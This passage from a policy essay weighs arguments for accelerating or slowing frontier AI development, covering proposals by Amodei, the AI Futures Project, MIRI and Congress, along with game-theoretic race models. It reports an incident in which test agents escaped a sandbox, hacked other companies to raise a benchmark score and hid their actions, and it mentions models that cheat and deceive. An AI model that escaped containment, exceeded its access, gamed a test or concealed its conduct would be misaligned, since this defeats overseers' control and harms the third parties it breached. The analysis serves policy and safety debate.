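With a hypothetical lead of eight months and r at three quarters, the lead would last 32 months. A complete stop would use it up in eight. The argument is therefore strong against a long unilateral halt but weak against a moderate slowdown of a year or two.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think it partly does. Advancing the frontier seems harder than catching up to it, and a trailing laboratory can train its model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese laboratories rely on this, slower American progress would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer. Going faster would then also do less to extend that lead.

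Their larger objection is that the first premise treats China's behaviour as fixed. A country that races because it fears a rival will race can give that rival a reason to start. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, because they think no government can be certain of this. A defender can reply that near certainty is enough. Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was fanciful because a government that took superintelligence seriously would also believe that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. Much of the disagreement is about whether American restraint would change what China does.

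This argument supports a limit on how far the United States slows down relative to China. It is not an objection to both countries slowing by the same amount, since that would leave the lead unchanged.

### A long wait is dangerous

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a third case for speed that is unrelated to winning. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives. Her argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that also includes the main argument against it.

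Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis developed. When one state arms to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it means to attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Striking early can then become rational. AI makes this worse because the important advances are in code, data and private data centres, where rivals cannot easily see them. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge one another.

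Kreps thinks AGI itself could then reduce the uncertainty, mainly as a forecasting tool. Before ordering a blockade, a government could simulate how its rival would interpret the move and whether the crisis would spread. If several governments used similar systems, their expectations might converge. Kreps assumes that governments could track one another's progress reasonably well through published test results and signs of how much compute each was using, without having to reveal how their models worked.

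This argument supports faster progress at the frontier but not a larger lead, because a project that raced ahead in secret would create the uncertainty that Kreps wants to end.

The historical example fits the argument badly. Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But those crises came after the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, and the world became safer only later, which suggests that the arrival of AGI would not by itself bring clarity.

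Faster progress also makes each year of the wait more uncertain. Suppose American intelligence about China's best system is six months old, and the system has been improving at the frontier rate. If time horizons double every seven months, as they did until 2025, the system's real horizon is about 1.8 times what Washington believes. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR more recently estimated, it is about 3.2 times. Halving the length of the dangerous period lowers the total risk only if the annual risk less than doubles.

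Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes the opposing case in the same collection, arguing that competition leads developers to cut corners. External testing that once took months now often takes days or weeks, though this is partly because procedures have improved. He and Kreps also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps's range looks long given the recent pace of progress, and if AGI is close, going faster would not bring it much sooner.

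Kreps anticipates some of these objections. A slow and fragmented path could fill the world with secret systems that are almost AGI and fail unpredictably, which might be worse than a quick path. Governments could track compute, audit hardware and measure data centres' electricity use. Kreps also welcomes the action plan's support for open-weight models, because outsiders can examine them. But Kreps grants that a state which is open while its rival is secretive may lose out. This is the serious difficulty, because the argument needs development to be both fast and visible, and a race gives each country a reason to hide what it is doing. Fast progress under agreed disclosure might well be safer than slow progress in secret, but nobody has shown that competition would produce such disclosure.

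### Delay costs lives

Roughly 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, each year of delay would mean many deaths that it might have prevented. Delay would also postpone gains in wealth, but that loss is easier to bear than the deaths because people would still become rich a year later.

The most careful recent version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who earlier did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The analysis takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist.

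The basic idea fits in one line. Let L be the average number of years that people have left without superintelligence, M the number they would have if it went well, and p the chance that it kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × M > L, or p < 1 − L/M.

For someone with 40 years left and 1,400 to gain, the limit on p is 97%. Bostrom has told critics that this does not make such a risk acceptable, since the simple model leaves out much, including who gets the extra years and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the first. His fuller models account for some of this, for example by giving later years less weight, and still often favour accepting a high risk of catastrophe. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date even earlier.

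This does not settle whether to wait another year, because waiting may make the launch safer. A simplified calculation shows what that depends on. If a share m of people now alive would die during the extra year, and the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by d, then waiting raises life expectancy when

d > (1 − p) × m / (1 − m).

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so m is roughly 0.75%. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. That reduction is small, so even someone who cares only about people alive today should prefer to wait if safety researchers can make modest progress.

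The best time to wait may be near the end, when researchers have the finished system to study. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's advice for many cases, which is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This supports speeding up frontier development until AGI and slowing it afterward. Which country reaches AGI first matters only if some countries would be more careful or more generous with it.

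The main reply is that the argument leaves out future generations. Because a ten-year delay would do them very little harm while extinction would prevent them from ever existing, even a small reduction in risk could justify a long wait if they count. Bostrom does not deny this. According to a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to study the question from that perspective too, and other important factors would matter in choosing the best date overall. He has also pointed out that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

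One version of the argument does count future people. McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and that a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. Delay will tend to make humanity safer if AI is a large part of the total risk of extinction, and less safe if it is a small part.

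A defender of going faster can also argue that waiting adds little safety, because researchers need more capable models to learn how to control them, and may need those models to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously but point out that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of models. Solving the technical problem also would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient AI could serve a dictator and could not by itself stop a rival from starting a preventive war. Those risks call for laws and treaties, which take time to make however capable the models are.

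### When speed and a lead conflict

The leader in AI can speed up development without extending its lead if its work reaches its rivals. If an American company publishes the weights of its best model, developers everywhere can build on it and patients may get new medicines sooner, but Chinese laboratories get the model as well. Leavy's two ways to win therefore conflict, because the more freely the United States gives away its best models, the harder it becomes to reach superintelligence alone. The action plan calls for an American victory and also endorses open-weight models, so it needs a rule for which models are too important to publish.

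A lead also improves safety only if the leading country uses it for safety work. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and its researchers ask for six months to test a system they do not understand. That delay would halve the lead. Aschenbrenner would allow it, since the lead was meant to provide time for such work, but a government that had told voters for years that every month counts might find it very hard to agree.

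Trying to widen the lead may also speed up both countries and leave the gap unchanged. If the United States doubles its spending and China does the same, superintelligence arrives sooner and neither country gains any time to make it safe. Aschenbrenner would consider this a failure, but someone who wanted the medical benefits early might welcome it, at least if the added danger was small.

If the United States and China instead both kept to a slowdown, the American lead would survive. People who want speed only to preserve that lead could doubt that China would comply, but they would have little reason to object if it did. Kreps would still worry about the longer wait, and people who make the cost-of-delay argument would still object to the deaths during it.

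## The case for slowing down

People who want AI to develop more slowly give much the same reason, but their proposals differ greatly. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking only for the means to slow down later. Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down now without stopping. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the United States and China to put off superintelligence until about 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

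| Proposal | What it would do | Who would act | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Develop the tools for a slowdown | The US government, with other countries | Nothing, since no restraint begins |
| Amodei's essays | Slow the frontier without stopping it | Companies, then democratic governments, then China if possible | Safety work catching up, or the risk of an authoritarian state getting ahead |
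| AI 2040: Plan A | Pause, then allow slow and open progress | The US and Chinese governments | The careful creation of superintelligence, around 2040 |
| MIRI's agreement | Halt dangerous advances | An international coalition | Confidence that development can continue safely |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI | Congress | For the pause, a working regulator with rules; for the ban, nothing |

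### Safeguards need time

Researchers need time to find out why a model misbehaves, fix it and check that the fix worked, and lawmakers need time to write rules. AI now improves faster than either group can work, and a company or country that waited for them would fall behind its rivals. All the proposals rest on this argument. It supports a restraint that binds several developers at once, but it does not show how strong the restraint should be or how long it should last.

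Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now supports a slowdown but writes that it made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so using them to study the dangers of AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

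Researchers already have models that cheat and deceive, and don't yet understand them well. This partly answers the objection that waiting adds little safety because researchers need more capable models to study. But the objection is still a reason to slow down rather than stop, because researchers who worked with today's models for ten years might learn less and less about the more capable systems that worry them.

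Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly, he thinks, because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. Second, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than a thousand agents took part. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

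The incident did little damage. Amodei worries that more capable agents with the same faults could do a great deal, and that within six to twelve months a group of them might take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is one executive's judgment. The incident itself is better evidence for slowing down, because it shows that a leading developer failed to foresee or contain what its own systems would do. Amodei says that milder versions have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The incident also led OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself.

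### Preparing the means

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked only that the US government back an international effort to develop the technical means and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave competitive pressure as the reason, since no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

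All the signatories work for companies that build frontier models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on July 28, the day the letter appeared. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Ilya Sutskever (formerly of OpenAI, now at Safe Superintelligence).

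Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want to prepare for coordination later and are not asking anyone to change the pace now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Someone who wants AI to go faster today could therefore sign the letter as insurance. If a serious danger appeared next year, a government would find it very hard to slow its own developers without being able to tell whether others had slowed down. The signatures show that many people with inside knowledge take this possibility seriously, but not how many would support an actual slowdown, because signing commits nobody to one.

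MIRI had already proposed something similar called an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. MIRI wants governments to build the switch and then use it. Both proposals would need mostly the same tools, such as ways to find large stocks of chips and check what they are being used for, so building these tools appeals to people who would disagree strongly about what to do afterwards.

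### Slowing down now

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else.

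By late November, Congress had passed no new laws in response, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore outlines legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also let the government block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

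The proposal that most directly concerns the pace of AI development is a waiting period. After training a much more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. It could presumably still sell the model or use it for safety work, and it could continue its research with older models. The wait would interrupt the feedback loop in AI research, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei wants to use domestic law to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion and want to deter by threatening sabotage.

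Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Amodei wants a law because a company can delay only briefly without losing its lead if its competitors keep going.

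Other companies have moved in the same direction. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models entirely.

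Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great. He also believes that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His belief about safety matters most to his disagreement with those who want a longer delay. A moderate slowdown is enough if he is right that careful work over a year or two can make the risks very small, but it only postpones the problem if nobody will know how to control superintelligence by then.

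### Whether the leaders are writing their own rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic is easy to accuse of this. It had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing when it warned in June 2026 that AI could soon start improving itself and called for a pause, and sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

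Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the charge without accusing Amodei of lying. Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published the September essay, and Karpf argues that each of the essay's proposals would help the company. Anthropic had already adopted the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve their current order, which benefits the leader.

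Karpf's most detailed objection is to the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earned similar salaries, the money would come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply to work there. Amodei points out that banks have supervisors on their premises, but they do so only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show that the problem is real, because the company decided how much of the evidence outsiders could read.

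The November essay answers part of this criticism. Karpf had objected that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei now says that only a law can make every company comply. He also opposes using federal law to override most stronger state rules, and would not let a company escape liability for harm by showing that it had complied. These positions suggest that he wants more than weak rules. But to make evaluators independent, a law would also have to settle who chooses them, who pays them and whether they can publish their findings.

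David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, criticizes the plan from the opposite side. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He said they should not seek an exemption from antitrust law or an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined AI companies.

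The two companies cannot slow the whole frontier alone, since Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories could continue. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe on the scale Amodei fears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but insufficient.

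After the November essay, Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that risk assessments and audits have fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to rules that cover every model. Lawmakers could address much of it by exempting small models, but safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The objection is weak against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models much more capable than their predecessors and so would mainly restrain the leading laboratories, including Anthropic.

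The signatories' motives cannot settle the matter. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative would disturb them. Karpf would readily agree that the signatories are sincere, but people can sincerely support rules that happen to favour their employer. The charge of capture is a good reason to have somebody other than Anthropic write the rules, but it is no reason to think current safeguards are adequate.

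### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wants to slow down without letting China get ahead. This puts a limit on the delay. By the earlier formula, an American lead of L months lasts L / (1 − r) months if American laboratories drop to a fraction r of their old pace and Chinese ones do not slow down. In each of those months the Americans fall another 1 − r months behind their old course, so by the end the slowdown has gained

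(1 − r) × L / (1 − r) = L months.

With a lead of eight months, the United States can delay its most capable systems by at most eight months before China catches up, but Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two. A slower pace would use up that lead sooner without allowing a longer delay.

The United States could slow down for longer only if China's progress also slowed. Amodei supports tighter export controls on chips for this purpose, and Chinese laboratories might slow down anyway to the extent that they copy American models. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would remove the limit on how long a slowdown could last.

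*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) makes this the main objection to the plan. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. A domestic slowdown therefore can't be enough, and the November essay says little about agreements with other countries. Lifland considers the waiting period a useful beginning, although even at 60 to 90 days it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

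Lifland advises the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. This would gain some time and show China that Washington was serious, and the two governments could then negotiate a long slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means. That fallback is close to what Amodei proposes now. He and Lifland disagree about whether to try for an agreement first, and whether the attempt is worth giving up part of the US lead.

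A slowdown that depends on staying ahead may still be a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as aiming both to arrive first and to go faster, and Amodei's plan keeps the first aim while giving up part of the second. The problem is that how cautious the United States could be would depend on China's progress. If Chinese laboratories sped up, American ones would have to do so too, whether or not the safety work was finished. Amodei could answer that some delay is better than none and that losing to an authoritarian state would be worse.

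Mowshowitz sees the same problem within the industry. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead by example in what he calls a race to the top on safety, but admits that a company at the front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing on both safety and capabilities, and encouraging others to do the same. If even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains don't justify the faster development. Amodei also says that a company can lead by example from second place, though less effectively, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic must be in front.

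The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI development needs to stop rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's approach to reducing speed in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop the car. He is especially scornful of the 14-day wait, since even if six more generations of models stood between automated research and superintelligence, the waits would add up to 84 days. The driving comparison is persuasive if researchers cannot tell how close the danger is. It is less persuasive if slower progress lets them see the danger coming, and much of Amodei's case depends on their being able to study each generation before the next arrives.

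### A delay until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its plan for a much longer delay. The plan is a detailed scenario, presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

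The plan, called Plan A, begins with a pause. As *A short summary of AI 2040* explains, each country declares its computing facilities, and the whole world stops training new models. Inspectors probably check that data centres only run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under new rules. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the principles behind them:

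- Developers may not use automated research to bring about a rapid jump in capability, so progress stays closer to its historical pace.
- Data centres that train frontier models publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Those that serve customers stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no project builds up an overwhelming lead.
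- If the agreement breaks down, computing power built since it began is destroyed, for instance through off-switches that the rival country controls.

These rules support one another. Publishing research makes racing less rewarding, because competitors can soon copy an advance. It also lets outside researchers find dangerous practices. The off-switches guard against a government that uses the years of restraint to build data centres and then leaves the agreement. They would also reduce the overhang, the unused potential that could let capability jump once the restraint ended. Plan A would make AI development visible, as Kreps wanted, but slow rather than fast.

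Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the plan, wants the extra decade for other reasons besides alignment. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that it would also help spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power. A domestic slowdown of some months would do little for those aims.

Secret projects are Plan A's most obvious weakness. No pause can stop all of them, and the longer a pause lasts, the more likely someone is to build superintelligence in secret. Published research would make this easier, because a secret laboratory could use everyone else's methods. But the laboratory would probably have far fewer chips than the legal projects, which would also be advancing, so Plan A's gradual progress is partly a protection against cheating.

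The plan would also require more of the two governments than any other proposal here except a halt. Each would publish its most valuable research and let the other disable part of its industry. Chinese state media have already denounced Amodei's much milder proposal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that starting with domestic rules may be better in reality, although the international agreement comes first in the scenario.

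### A halt or a ban

MIRI wants governments to halt dangerous AI advances. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips so that they could check one another's compliance, and forbid research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. The halt would have no set end date and would last until development could continue without risking human extinction, international instability or misuse by malicious actors.

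Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Scher and colleagues doubt that the two countries would trust each other, so they make verification central to their proposed agreement. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

A halt is simpler to define than the slowdown in Plan A. Inspectors who found a very large training run during a halt would know that somebody had broken the rules, while under Plan A they would have to decide whether the run was permitted. But violating a halt would matter more, because a secret project with 100,000 chips could become the frontier during a long halt, while under Plan A it might stay well behind the legal frontier. Lifland would accept either agreement, so the two proposals are much closer to each other than to Amodei's position.

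Sanders and Casar instead propose using American criminal law. Congress has not passed their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3, 2026. The bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models.

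The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term includes a system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the first criterion, a model that did legal, medical and programming work only about as well as people might qualify. A permanent ban could therefore cover systems that Amodei and the AI Futures Project would allow, and perhaps some that companies already sell.

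The bill would also bind American developers without binding anyone else. It would direct the government to seek agreements to keep superintelligence from being built anywhere (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but Congress can't make China sign them. If China refused, the United States would lose its lead at the fastest possible rate. Supporters might answer that superintelligence is as dangerous to the country that builds it as to its rivals, so giving up the race is no loss. That is reasonable if control is impossible, but harder to defend if China might build a superintelligence and keep control of it.

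### The benefits people would lose

Every delay postpones the good AI could do for people. Amodei feels this strongly. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he argues that progress under his plan would still seem fast. By the calculation in the case for speed, a small gain in safety would justify a year's delay.

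Ten years is a much larger demand. About 7.5% of the people now alive would die during the delay. By the same formula, with the risk of catastrophe again at 20%, the delay would have to reduce it by

0.8 × 0.075 / 0.925 ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points, roughly a third of the whole. Someone who expects a decade of open research to solve alignment will find this easy to accept. Someone who agrees with Amodei that a year or two might be enough will think most of the decade wasted. The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that all the medical gains depend on superintelligence. Giving weight to future generations, or expecting slower AI to cure some diseases along the way, makes the longer delay look better.

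A permanent ban is the hardest to justify on these terms, because it gives up the benefits of superintelligence even if safety later improves. In Bostrom's example, giving up superintelligence forever makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe would stay above 97%. The case for a ban is much stronger if future people count, or if one expects superintelligence to give a few companies or governments power over everyone else even when it works as intended. A halt that ends when a set condition is met avoids this problem in principle, but someone would have to decide when that had happened, and a government that had spent ten years warning its citizens about superintelligence might never declare the condition met.

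## When rivalry makes racing the rational choice

People who want to halt AI and people who want to race often agree about the danger but disagree about whether a government that sees it can safely hold back while a rival keeps building. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what Washington and Beijing would each have to believe for racing to make sense, though it can't predict what either will do.

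### Two dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, so both do, and they end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Promises of restraint don't prevent the race, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

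In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side can gain by changing course alone. An agreement to show restraint can last without punishments as long as each side is confident that the other will keep it.

The size of the risk decides which game the two countries are playing. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that winning the race is worth 50 to a country, joint restraint 20, domination by the rival −60 and a catastrophe −100. Racing brings catastrophe with chance p, whoever races, and two racers are equally likely to win. A country that races against a restrained rival can then expect

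50(1 − p) − 100p = 50 − 150p.

If both race and avoid catastrophe, the average of winning and losing is −5. Including catastrophe, each can expect −5(1 − p) − 100p. The full set of payoffs is:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 20 | −60 − 40p |
| Race | 50 − 150p | −5 − 95p |

Racing is better than restraint against a racing rival whenever the risk p is below 100%, but against a restrained rival it is better only when p is below 20%, and restraint is better above that. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma at a 10% risk and a trust dilemma at 30%.

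Above the threshold, a government still has to decide how far to trust its rival. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

q > 55(1 − p) / (25 + 95p).

Just above the threshold, the government needs to be almost certain. At a 30% risk it needs to be about 72% sure, and at a 50% risk only 38% sure.

The right policy depends on which side of the threshold the countries are on. Below it, reassurance achieves nothing, and governments have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing to share the benefits or by threatening to disable a racing project, as MAIM would. Above it, governments mainly need to use verification to make each side confident that the other is holding back. On either side of the threshold, a country is worse off holding back alone against a rival that is certain to race.

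### What moves the threshold

In any game of this form, racing against a restrained rival stops paying when p passes

(W − R) / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning, R the value of joint restraint and D the harm a catastrophe would do. In the example this is 30/150, or 0.2. The cost of losing the race does not appear.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, uses a similar game to answer the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that states cannot avoid racing unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post sets the value of joint restraint at zero, so the threshold is W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. Ash's figure is right only if D is no larger than W. If D is nine times W, a 10% risk is enough to make an agreement stable, and if it is 99 times W, 1% is enough. A commenter objected that a leader who hoped superintelligence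 would cure ageing might value winning about as highly as survival, which would raise the threshold.

The fear of losing still matters, because it raises how sure a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose that domination means a loss of 600 in the example instead of 60. The threshold stays at 20%, but at a 30% risk a government must now be 94% sure that its rival will hold back. Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret is therefore a good reason to demand strict verification, but it doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

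The example is also simplified in several ways. In it, each country is a single decision-maker that chooses once and agrees with the other about every number. Joint restraint lasts and carries no danger of its own, and one country racing creates as much danger as two. The only options are to race or hold back, whereas most real proposals concern how fast to go.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, come closer to a choice of pace. In their model, from the research organisation RAND, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a baseline speed and a faster, less careful one. Coming first is worth A and coming second B. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than a half, of coming first. The game is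 a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone: the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If haste barely improves a country's chances, a modest shared risk is enough to make restraint stable.

When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, steady profits along the way can support restraint, because a country that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. This works best while AGI seems distant. As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more, and restraint becomes harder to maintain if that prize outweighs the shared risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic result. The countries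 sabotage each other in the one-off game, and repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds growing existential risks that both countries share.

If the danger is small enough, there may be no dilemma. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 each, minus the expected loss from disaster. Both players therefore do better if neither develops safely, until the risk of disaster passes about 13%. A government that saw so little danger would have no reason to want an agreement.

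### How racers give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that every team races and models how much safety each gives up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

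If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as teams or hostility increase, and rises with μ, because cutting corners matters less when teams differ greatly in ability. The table below applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2, so that differences in ability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from abandoning safety altogether. It gives the chance of disaster.

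| What each team knows | Two teams, full hostility | Five teams, full hostility | Two teams, half hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Surprisingly, teams are generally more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind also knows how little safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to respond. But when hostility is low and ability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only their own capability. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and ability counts for a lot, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

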